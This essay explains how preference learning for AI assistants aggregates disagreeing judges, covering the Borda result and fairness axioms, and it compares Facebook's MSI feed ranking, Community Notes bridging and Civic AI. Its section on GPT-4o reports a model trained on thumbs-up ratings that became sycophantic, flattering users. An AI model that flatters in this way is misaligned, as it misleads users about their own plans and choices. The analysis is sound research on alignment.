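Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%. Engineers look for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. The formula ignores who made each judgement, so it treats two people disagreeing the same way as one person wavering.

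Training can then magnify small differences in score. In the idealised case, it multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 10, a lead of 0.2 points makes one about seven times as likely as the other.

### The hidden Borda count

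Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what these scores mean when judges differ in ways the data don't record, such as their income or how they understood the instructions. Given unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the share of judges who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

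If the model predicts that an answer will win fewer comparisons than it actually does, raising its score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores rank the answers by their actual wins.

Suppose 55% of judges rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows what share of judges prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column. Adding up the shares in each row ranks the answers in the same order as averaging them.

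| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B gets the highest reward, although most judges prefer A to B. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so the model predicts that 63% of judges prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

If the engineers remove C, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Every judge thinks C is worse than B, yet including C changes whether the assistant learns to give A or B. Arrow's independence condition rules this out. If engineers draw both answers in each comparison at random from a pool, B gets the higher reward only when C makes up more than a tenth of the pool.

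Language models make this worse because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. A few paraphrases of C could take it past a tenth. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that gives less weight to an answer when many others are similar to it, but engineers must still decide what counts as similar.

Reducing each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the reward model can change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many companies do this. It produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under this rule A wins, because it beats both rivals. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design loss functions, the formulas engineers minimise when fitting a model, to match different voting rules.

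### A fault, or a rough measure of strength?

Borda's supporters can argue that B deserved to win. Under the usual rule, each judge gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. The 55% who prefer A rank it just above B, so each gives A 1 point more than B. The 45% who prefer B rank it two places above A, with C in between, so each gives B 2 points more than A. For every 100 judges, the minority's preference therefore counts for 90 points against the majority's 55.

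Maskin (2025) defends this use of C in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that Arrow's condition is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. His weaker version lets the choice between A and B also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this version along with several other conditions that common voting rules meet. But Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken Arrow's condition differently and arrive at another rule, Split Cycle, so relaxing independence doesn't by itself lead to Borda.

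The number of options in between is also a crude measure of how strong a preference is. If C is a paraphrase of A, the minority may barely care which of the three they get. And when there are only two options, nothing can come between them, so Borda reduces to majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If leaving the grants out makes each of 80 richer students 1 unit better off and each of 20 poorer students 20 units worse off, the total falls by 320. But the reward model still scores leaving them out higher, because 80 students prefer it and only 20 don't.

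Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons, whether Borda or any other, can always rank answers by their average utility, because populations with different strengths of preference can produce identical data. Borda does give the right order if the differences between judges are spread the same way around every answer's average. That is plausible when the differences come from random carelessness, but not for Pell Grants, where one group has far more at stake.

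Collecting slightly more information can help. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons from each judge, instead of one, reveal what kinds of people are in the population, if certain other conditions hold. How long people take to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Judges who understand the Borda count also have a reason to lie. In the example, the 55% could pretend to prefer C to B. A would still score 1.10, but C would rise to 1.00 and B would fall to 0.90, so A, their favourite, would win.

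Users already try to steer shared systems. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* surveyed 100 people who use recommenders, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some users do this to help others. The paper simulated readers of popular young-adult novels on the book site Goodreads adding neglected books to their shelves. Recommendations improved for the minority of readers who liked those books, and overall accuracy barely changed. According to the paper's theory, users who want to help a minority have to inflate their ratings enough for the system to learn the minority's tastes, but not so much that it classifies them as part of the minority.

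### Overruling everybody

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from an answer's features, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that if a model scores answers by adding up weighted features, any of the usual fitting methods can make it rank B above A even when every judge prefers A. The model can also fail to produce the majority's ranking when one exists and the model could represent it.

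*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with a single judge. In the version below, the judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. The model has to learn these two weights, but the squares of its learned weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Judge's value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
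| P | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The judge prefers R to Q, but the model learns to rank Q above R. P differs greatly from the other two in accuracy and appears in two of the three comparisons, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on accuracy. Real reward models don't necessarily have an explicit limit on their weights, but disagreement between judges also limits them, because large weights make the model confidently wrong about the minority's preferences.

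Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Balancing the data works better. If comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all the differences are the same size, a simple weighted model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict a consistent majority.

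Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. They fill the ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider the answers that the model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most head-to-head wins. Their rule satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that the model could represent each judge's own ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and penalise the model for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset of human preferences, their method produced 16.12% fewer violations than standard fitting.

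Large groups of judges rarely agree completely, so a method's failure to respect unanimous preferences is less worrying in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the unanimity condition to principles instead of people. If a company trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, an answer that is better than another on all three counts should get the higher reward, but standard training doesn't guarantee this.

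### Doing without a single score

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the assistant so that, on average, judges prefer its answers to any rival's at least half the time. It doesn't give answers scores. For the three friends, the assistant would choose each film with a probability of one third. In the 55–45 example, it would always give A.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare Nash learning with RLHF by how much average utility each can lose in the worst case. They measure this loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves. Distortion depends on how reliably people choose the option they prefer, which is represented by β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. At β = 10, for example, the best policy could give people about five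 times as much utility on average as the one a method finds. Nash learning achieves the β/2 limit. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β if training has to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

Those are worst cases, so they don't show which method would do better with ordinary users. Nash learning would still leave out the Pell Grants, because a majority prefers them left out.

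In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start with decisions that affect several people, such as who gets a kidney. They summarise a system by its impact, a list of how much more or less of each feature its decisions deliver on average than a coin toss between the options would. A person's welfare is the sum of those amounts, weighted by how much the person cares about each feature.

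Suppose a system's impact is 0.3 on one feature and −0.1 on another. Someone who weights them 2 and 1 gains 0.5, while someone who weights them 1 and 5 loses 0.2 and would be better off with the coin. A designer can prevent such losses by setting a floor of 0 on everybody's welfare. An impact of 0.15 and −0.03 would give the two people 0.27 and 0, so the total would fall from 0.30 to 0.27. The floor is a compromise between adding up welfare and limiting what any one person can lose for the sake of others.

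Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, in their model, pooled RLHF has the same average impact as picking a random judge for each decision and doing what that judge would do. This holds if the system faces the same mix of decisions in use as in training. If judges also choose reliably, none of them can gain by lying, since each affects only the decisions for which they are picked. Siththaranjan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about lying because they assume that the system always chooses the answer with the highest reward. Judges have little reason to lie if the system gives A 55% of the time, but if it always gives the winning answer, they can gain by lying to change which answer wins.

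Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rules on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, pooled RLHF, the random-judge rule and even maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average somewhat, mostly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

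These results depend on comparing the strengths of people's preferences, which the researchers inferred from the choices people made. In their formula, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences, so a tired judge who has strong views but clicks carelessly could receive too little weight.

### Keeping groups apart

A company could also avoid combining everybody's preferences. Some methods sort judges into groups and fit a reward model to each group. Others fit a small set of reward models that together reproduce how often people choose each answer. The assistant can then show several answers, or use the model that best matches the person asking. Personalised methods estimate each user's preferences from a few choices, by treating those preferences as a mixture of patterns found in many people.

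Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single model that records disagreement by estimating a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on comparisons that some judges had made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. The best version of their model, with answers ranked by the low end of each range, ranked the harmful answer higher for 13% and was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers. Using the low end helps because an answer that one group of judges would score very badly ranks low even if the other group would score it highly.

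Personalisation resolves the 55–45 dispute if an answer affects only the person who reads it, since the assistant can give A to some users and B to others. Personalisation can't settle who gets a kidney, because only one patient can receive it. It can also do harm when an assistant helps one person at another's expense. A restaurant owner who asks for fake reviews of a rival may be pleased with them, but the reward leaves out the preferences of the rival and of the diners who trust the reviews. Including those preferences brings back the problem of combining conflicting ones. Halpern and colleagues add that a personalised assistant, like a personalised feed, may narrow what its users see.

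### When users rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together might have made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened its "primary reward signal".

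Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good A/B test results persuaded the company to release it anyway. The tests measured side-by-side preferences, how much people used the model, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Including those ratings made the tests a poor check on a model trained to earn a thumbs-up.

A better voting rule would not have prevented this. If nearly everyone prefers a flattering answer when they first read it, majority rule, the Borda count and Nash learning will all select it. Personalisation could make the problem worse by giving the most flattery to the people who respond to it most favourably. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is the same mistake as treating an impulsive click as a considered preference. For example, someone who gives a thumbs-up to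 praise for a bad business plan may change their mind after losing their savings.

### Comparing the rules

Without training a new assistant, researchers could test whether the Borda rule measures strength of preference. They could ask people to rank several answers and say how long they would wait to get their favourite instead of another one. If the rule does measure strength of preference, people who place more answers between the two should be willing to wait longer. If they aren't, or if adding paraphrases changes the rankings but not the waiting times, Maskin's argument gives companies little reason to use the rule. Waiting is an imperfect measure because some people are busier than others, but unlike a payment it doesn't automatically give richer people more influence.

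Comparing whole systems would take more work. Engineers could train otherwise identical assistants on one set of judgements that records who made each one, using a different method for each assistant: pooled rewards, majority labels, Nash learning or welfare floors. As in the proposed test of feeds, people would try each assistant and then choose one to keep. These people shouldn't be the original judges. The researchers should also survey people affected by what the assistants did for others.

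They could also offer some judges a bonus if the finished assistant favours their side, to see which rules are easiest to manipulate. To catch flattery, they would need to show users the advice again a month after they rated it and ask whether it had turned out well.

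## Can a system used by millions serve particular relationships?

The voting rules that researchers propose for AI assistants ignore relationships between judges. A designer could include relationships in the score, for instance by counting a comment from your sister more than the same comment from a stranger. Facebook tried this in January 2018, when it began ordering its News Feed by a measure it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

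Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being. He said research had shown that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

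### Points for friendship

Under the new measure, each interaction with a post earned points.

| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, also worked from the leaked documents and gives the same values, except for an RSVP to an event, which she puts at 15 points and Hagey and Horwitz put at 30. She adds that a comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

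To help set these numbers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the formula gave more weight to the type. If interactions between close friends counted in full, closeness could change a score about threefold, while the type could change it thirtyfold. A stranger's comment earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from close friends.

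Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected the company's own interest in keeping people posting.

### An angrier feed

The change had some of the effects Facebook hoped for. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. The number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at News Feeds increased.

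But a comment earned the same points whether it was a condolence or an insult. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. A list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

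Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

But publishers and parties had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame Facebook. The evidence about reshares is stronger because Facebook ran tests. The platform's ranking favoured posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

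When a team proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to the team leader's memo, he wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Any fix to MSI therefore had to avoid materially lowering MSI, which ruled out fixes that worked by removing many angry comments.

Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, first to 1.5 points and then, in a revision planned for October 2020, to zero. Metz quotes a document showing that employees had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. A weight of zero also ignores some of the support between friends that the measure was meant to reward, such as when a friend clicks "angry" on the news that you were unfairly sacked.

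Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021, defends the 2018 change as the product of well-being research that the company kept refining. It denies that ranking on one platform can explain a whole society's divisions. American polarisation began rising decades before social media existed, and has fallen in some countries where many people use social media. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint from Facebook's own researchers, who thought the ranking gave parties and publishers a reason to be more negative.

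Ranking may also change the relationships it is supposed to serve. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranked feeds had removed most of the downside of adding a friend, since people seldom see posts from friends who bore them. Friending someone used to mean "I care about you", the employee wrote, but had come to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Some colleagues disagreed. If the employee was right, Facebook was using friendship to weight its scores while its ranking made friendship on the site mean less.

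### Adding and multiplying approval

Designers can also change how a score combines the opinions of people who disagree. Bridging-based ranking places content higher when people who usually disagree approve of it. Suppose a platform's users form two equally large camps. The table shows the percentage of each camp that approves of each of two posts.

| Post | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
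| A | 95 | 30 | 125 | 2,850 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 115 | 3,300 |

Adding the percentages puts A first, while multiplying them puts B first. With multiplication, a change in approval counts for more in the camp where approval is lower. Losing five points in camp 1 would cut A's product by a nineteenth, while losing five points in camp 2 would cut it by a sixth.

Ranking items by the product of the two camps' approval rates can put a less popular item first. With 1,000 people in each camp, B ranks first even though 1,250 people approve of A and 1,150 approve of B. The product also gives each camp the same influence regardless of size. If camp 1 had 1,800 members and camp 2 had 200, B would still rank first, although 1,770 people would approve of A and 1,190 of B. Someone therefore has to decide which divisions deserve this protection. If both camps enjoy jokes about a small religious minority that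 the formula doesn't treat as a camp, a bridging rule will promote the jokes.

### How Community Notes measures support

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system decides which notes everyone can see beneath a post, but it doesn't rank the posts themselves.

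In the pilot version, launched in 2021, X showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, recount that volunteers tended to approve of notes by people on their own side, so X adopted a bridging algorithm. In outline, it assumes that

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's support + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

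X places raters on a viewpoint scale without asking about their politics. A computer looks for the numbers that best fit everyone's ratings, which puts people who regularly disagree at opposite ends of the scale. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this scale closely matches the political left and right. When left-leaning raters like a left-leaning note, the last term in the formula accounts for much of their approval. X shows a note only if the support that viewpoint doesn't explain is above a threshold.

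Suppose 90 raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 on the right have +1. On the left, 90% rate note P helpful, and on the right, 10% do. On each side, 70% rate note Q helpful. In a simple vote, P wins by 82 to 70. Suppose also that the baseline and everyone's leniency are zero. P's ratings then fit support of 0.5 and slant of −0.4, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the left and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the right. Q has support of 0.7 and no slant, so Q wins on support.

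This simplified rule is milder than multiplication. It gives posts A and B supports of 0.625 and 0.575, so A would still come first. It mainly corrects for differences in how many people from each camp rate, and the threshold then excludes notes that only one camp likes. Li and Bakker explain that the real algorithm also pulls support towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a good note may stay hidden until enough people rate it.

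### Effects, speed and coverage

In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used 2023 data to estimate that a visible note on an X post reduced later reposts by 46.1%. Over a post's lifetime the reduction was only 11.6%, because most reposting happened before the note appeared. X showed notes on only 16.9% of the posts for which volunteers had proposed one. If those posts were as popular as the rest, notes prevented about 2% of reposts across all posts with proposed notes. These figures come from the February 2025 version of the study, and the journal PNAS issued a correction to the published article in March 2026.

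An overall effect that small would be hard to detect. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* finds no evidence that introducing the programme significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggests that notes may arrive too late.

Notes have been slow to appear. Mohammadi and colleagues' review cites an average delay of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* examined popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% of the sampled claims received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

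*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that only about 10% of notes earned the helpful status they need to appear, and that the share was falling. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that each step up in the difficulty of checking a post reduced the odds of a visible note by about 19%.

Other posts divide the raters. Users proposed 90 notes on Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, the most for any post in the programme's first four years, and X showed none of them. Raters can also stop agreeing after a note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, more often when the post was about politics or health.

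Bridging therefore works least well on the false claims that one camp most wants to believe. Supporters of the system can argue that a correction backed by only one camp would convince few people in the other, and that the pilot showed what happens without the requirement. They can also cite University of Rochester researchers, who found that people were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes were visible only to volunteers.

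But agreement about a note doesn't make the conversation friendlier. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found 13.2% more anger in replies after a note appeared. Some of this may be justified anger at whoever posted the falsehood.

Many of these figures predate September 2025, when X began letting AI systems propose notes. Human volunteers still decide which ones to show. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86%. Their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time, so the delays may have shortened.

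Li and Bakker tested a different AI writer over three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all found the AI notes more helpful on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes), but the AI writer usually got access to posts later and its notes received fewer ratings.

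AI writers might still not fill the worst gap in coverage. Miller and colleagues trained their writer on what raters had found helpful before. The writer discards drafts that are unlikely to win approval and deletes its proposals if early ratings are poor. This saves volunteers' time, but a writer trained this way may learn to avoid addressing false claims that the two camps are bound to disagree about.

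### Ranking by community

Community Notes shows that bridging can select corrections, which is easier than deciding what a whole feed should contain. The Twitter audit tried one modest method for feeds, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) rewarded good conversation more directly, using software to identify constructive and curious comments on news stories and rank them higher. Readers then saw the discussion as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

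*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes redesigning the feed around communities. They argue that platforms use people's social ties to choose content but take no responsibility for how that content affects those ties. Their platform would label each item with the community it helps to bridge or balance. You might learn, for example, that both the cyclists and the drivers in your town liked an article about parking, which an ordinary feed would not show you.

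A system could let advertisers target a community only with its consent, which the community would give in exchange for money or more weight in the ranking. This would give groups some bargaining power that individual users lack. It could also favor the groups advertisers most want to reach, so that a club of wine collectors has more influence than a support group for people in debt. The Kaldor–Hicks test similarly gives the most influence to people with money.

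MSI, Community Notes and prosocial media still turn people's reactions into objectives, but they differ in what they count and how they combine it. A bridging score can be a better proxy than total comments, but people can also learn to game it, for instance by posting bland remarks that nobody minds.

### Civic AI

Tang and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, want to do more than improve a system's objective. Their approach, Civic AI, applies Tronto's phases of care to how people build and govern AI systems. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out six principles, and the project's website, *Civic AI*, suggests how to put them into practice.

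| Principle | What it asks | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Listen before acting | Use bridging algorithms to find what people's local stories have in common |
| Responsibility | Keep commitments | Sign contracts with deadlines and money held in escrow |
| Competence | Do the work well and safely | Get fast feedback, and stop automatically when something goes wrong |
| Responsiveness | Let the people affected judge the results | Use tests the community wrote, and explain contested outcomes in public |
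| Solidarity | Make cooperation benefit everyone | Let people take their data to another service |
| Symbiosis | Stay local, temporary and limited | Shut the system down when the community no longer needs it |

The first five follow Tronto closely, and the sixth is an addition. Tang and Green compare a good system to a *kami*, a Shinto spirit that watches over one particular place. For example, an assistant might help the residents of a housing estate settle noise complaints and arrange lifts to hospital. They would write the tests it has to pass, and they could replace it or switch it off. It would have no reason to attract users from the next estate.

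Tang and Green also see this limit as a safety feature, because a system that doesn't need to grow has less reason to accumulate power or resist being turned off. They acknowledge that engineers would have to build such limits deliberately, and present Civic AI as a complement to existing safety research.

*Civic AI* maintains that the measure of success is the health of relationships, not a score. But the site also offers metrics for each principle, and it suggests listening through a bridging algorithm, which combines many people's views. Its approach therefore still relies on aggregation, but it lets the people affected choose the measures, challenge the results and end the arrangement. Facebook's users had none of these powers when an angry reaction was worth five points.

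### Taiwan's scam advertisements

Tang's main example comes from Taiwan, where fraudsters were using AI-generated likenesses of celebrities to advertise fake investments. In March 2024 the digital ministry, which Tang then led, texted randomly chosen people to invite them to discuss the problem, and 447 did so online in small groups. Their proposals included making platforms verify who was behind each advertisement and holding platforms liable for losses if they failed to act. By Tang's account, 85% of participants endorsed the package. Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that July, and Tang says scam advertisements later fell by 94%.

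The endorsement is impressive for a random group, though it measures agreement only among people who took part in the discussion. The fall is harder to interpret. The law threatened platforms with penalties, and a government could have passed it without consulting anybody. Police and the platforms were also acting against fraud at the time, and a before-and-after figure can't separate these causes. It also doesn't show how much less money people lost, since fraudsters who can't buy advertisements may send private messages instead.

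The assembly might have made the law easier to pass, since legislators could tell the platforms that ordinary citizens had asked for it. Researchers could test this by comparing the bill with similar ones that had no assembly behind them. Even if deliberation did help, the case supports only part of Civic AI. A few hundred strangers helped shape one rule for about 23 million people, which is quite different from a local assistant looking after the ties between neighbours.

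### Four objections

Care may not scale. An aide can learn what a frail woman needs by visiting her every day, but a platform with a billion users can't hire enough people to do that for everyone. Tang and Green would answer that a local system doesn't have to scale, because each community can have its own. But somebody in each community still has to write the tests, hear the appeals and check the results. Even Community Notes runs short of volunteers, though it asks them for little more than a rating. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to reach the public. Software could draft the tests and summarise the appeals, but if it also judged the results, the residents would no longer be in charge.

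Communities can also exclude people. Homeowners on the estate might write tests that ignore tenants, or use the assistant to collect complaints about a family they want to drive out. The solidarity principle lets the family leave with their data, but this helps only if another group will take them in. Goodin's lifeguard example suggests a better safeguard. When a community fails someone, the general duty to help returns to everyone else, so a public service should be available to people whom no group serves, and it would have to treat strangers impartially.

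Somebody must also settle conflicts between communities. If one estate's assistant negotiates for a bus route that another estate's assistant opposes, attending closely to each group's needs won't settle where the bus goes. A bridging rule could help find a route that both accept, but if there isn't one, a council or a court has to decide. It will need a principle for comparing claims, such as the total benefit or the strongest individual need. Tang and Green can accept this, since Taiwan also needed its parliament. Civic AI would then affect which proposals reach the council and whether people feel heard, but the council would still face the older disputes about aggregation.

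The objection closest to Weil and Murdoch is that simulated attentiveness may replace the human kind. Suppose an assistant asks a widower every evening how he is and remembers his answers. His daughter, reassured, begins to phone once a month instead of once a week. He may give the assistant excellent ratings, and its records would not show that he has lost anything. *Civic AI* says a system should tend a community's relationships without replacing them. An assistant built on that principle might notice that he has stopped mentioning his friends and offer to arrange a lift to their weekly card game. But a company that earns money from conversations has a reason to build one that replaces those relationships. Some people, though, have no one to phone them, and for them the fair comparison may be between the assistant and no company at all.

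### Better sums or local control?

If a well-run local system does good, supporters of better objectives can argue that the residents chose better rules, which a company could copy and apply everywhere. Supporters of relational design can argue instead that people behave differently when they have made the rules themselves and can change them. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

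Researchers could recruit several hundred existing groups, such as parents' associations and patients' groups, and give each an online forum with an AI assistant. They would divide the groups at random into four sets:

- **Engagement.** The forum shows whatever gets the most replies and reactions.
- **Bridging.** The forum uses a fixed bridging formula that the researchers designed.
- **Local control.** The group starts with the same formula, but can change it, hear appeals and switch the assistant off.
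- **Copied rules.** Each group gets the rules that a similar group under local control chose, but can't change them.

If local control did better than bridging but no better than copied rules, the benefit would come from the rules, and companies could get it by improving their objectives. If local control also did better than copied rules, then either having authority over the system would matter in itself, or groups would need rules too specific to them to copy. If it did no better than the fixed formula, the time members spent governing the forum would be hard to justify.

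Counting replies would bias the comparison towards the first set, so the researchers should ask whether people who needed help got it, and from whom. They should follow members for at least a year, because enthusiasm for running a forum may fade. They should also interview people who left or whom the group turned away, because a close community is most likely to fail these people, and an average over contented members would leave them out.

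A separate trial could address the worry about the widower. Older people living alone would receive no assistant, one designed to keep them company, or one designed to put them in touch with other people. Researchers would measure loneliness and record visits and calls from friends and relatives. If the companion reduced loneliness without reducing visits, there would be much less reason to fear that it replaces people. If both fell, people who care only about how the widower feels would call the companion a success, but care ethicists would want to know what had happened between him and his daughter.
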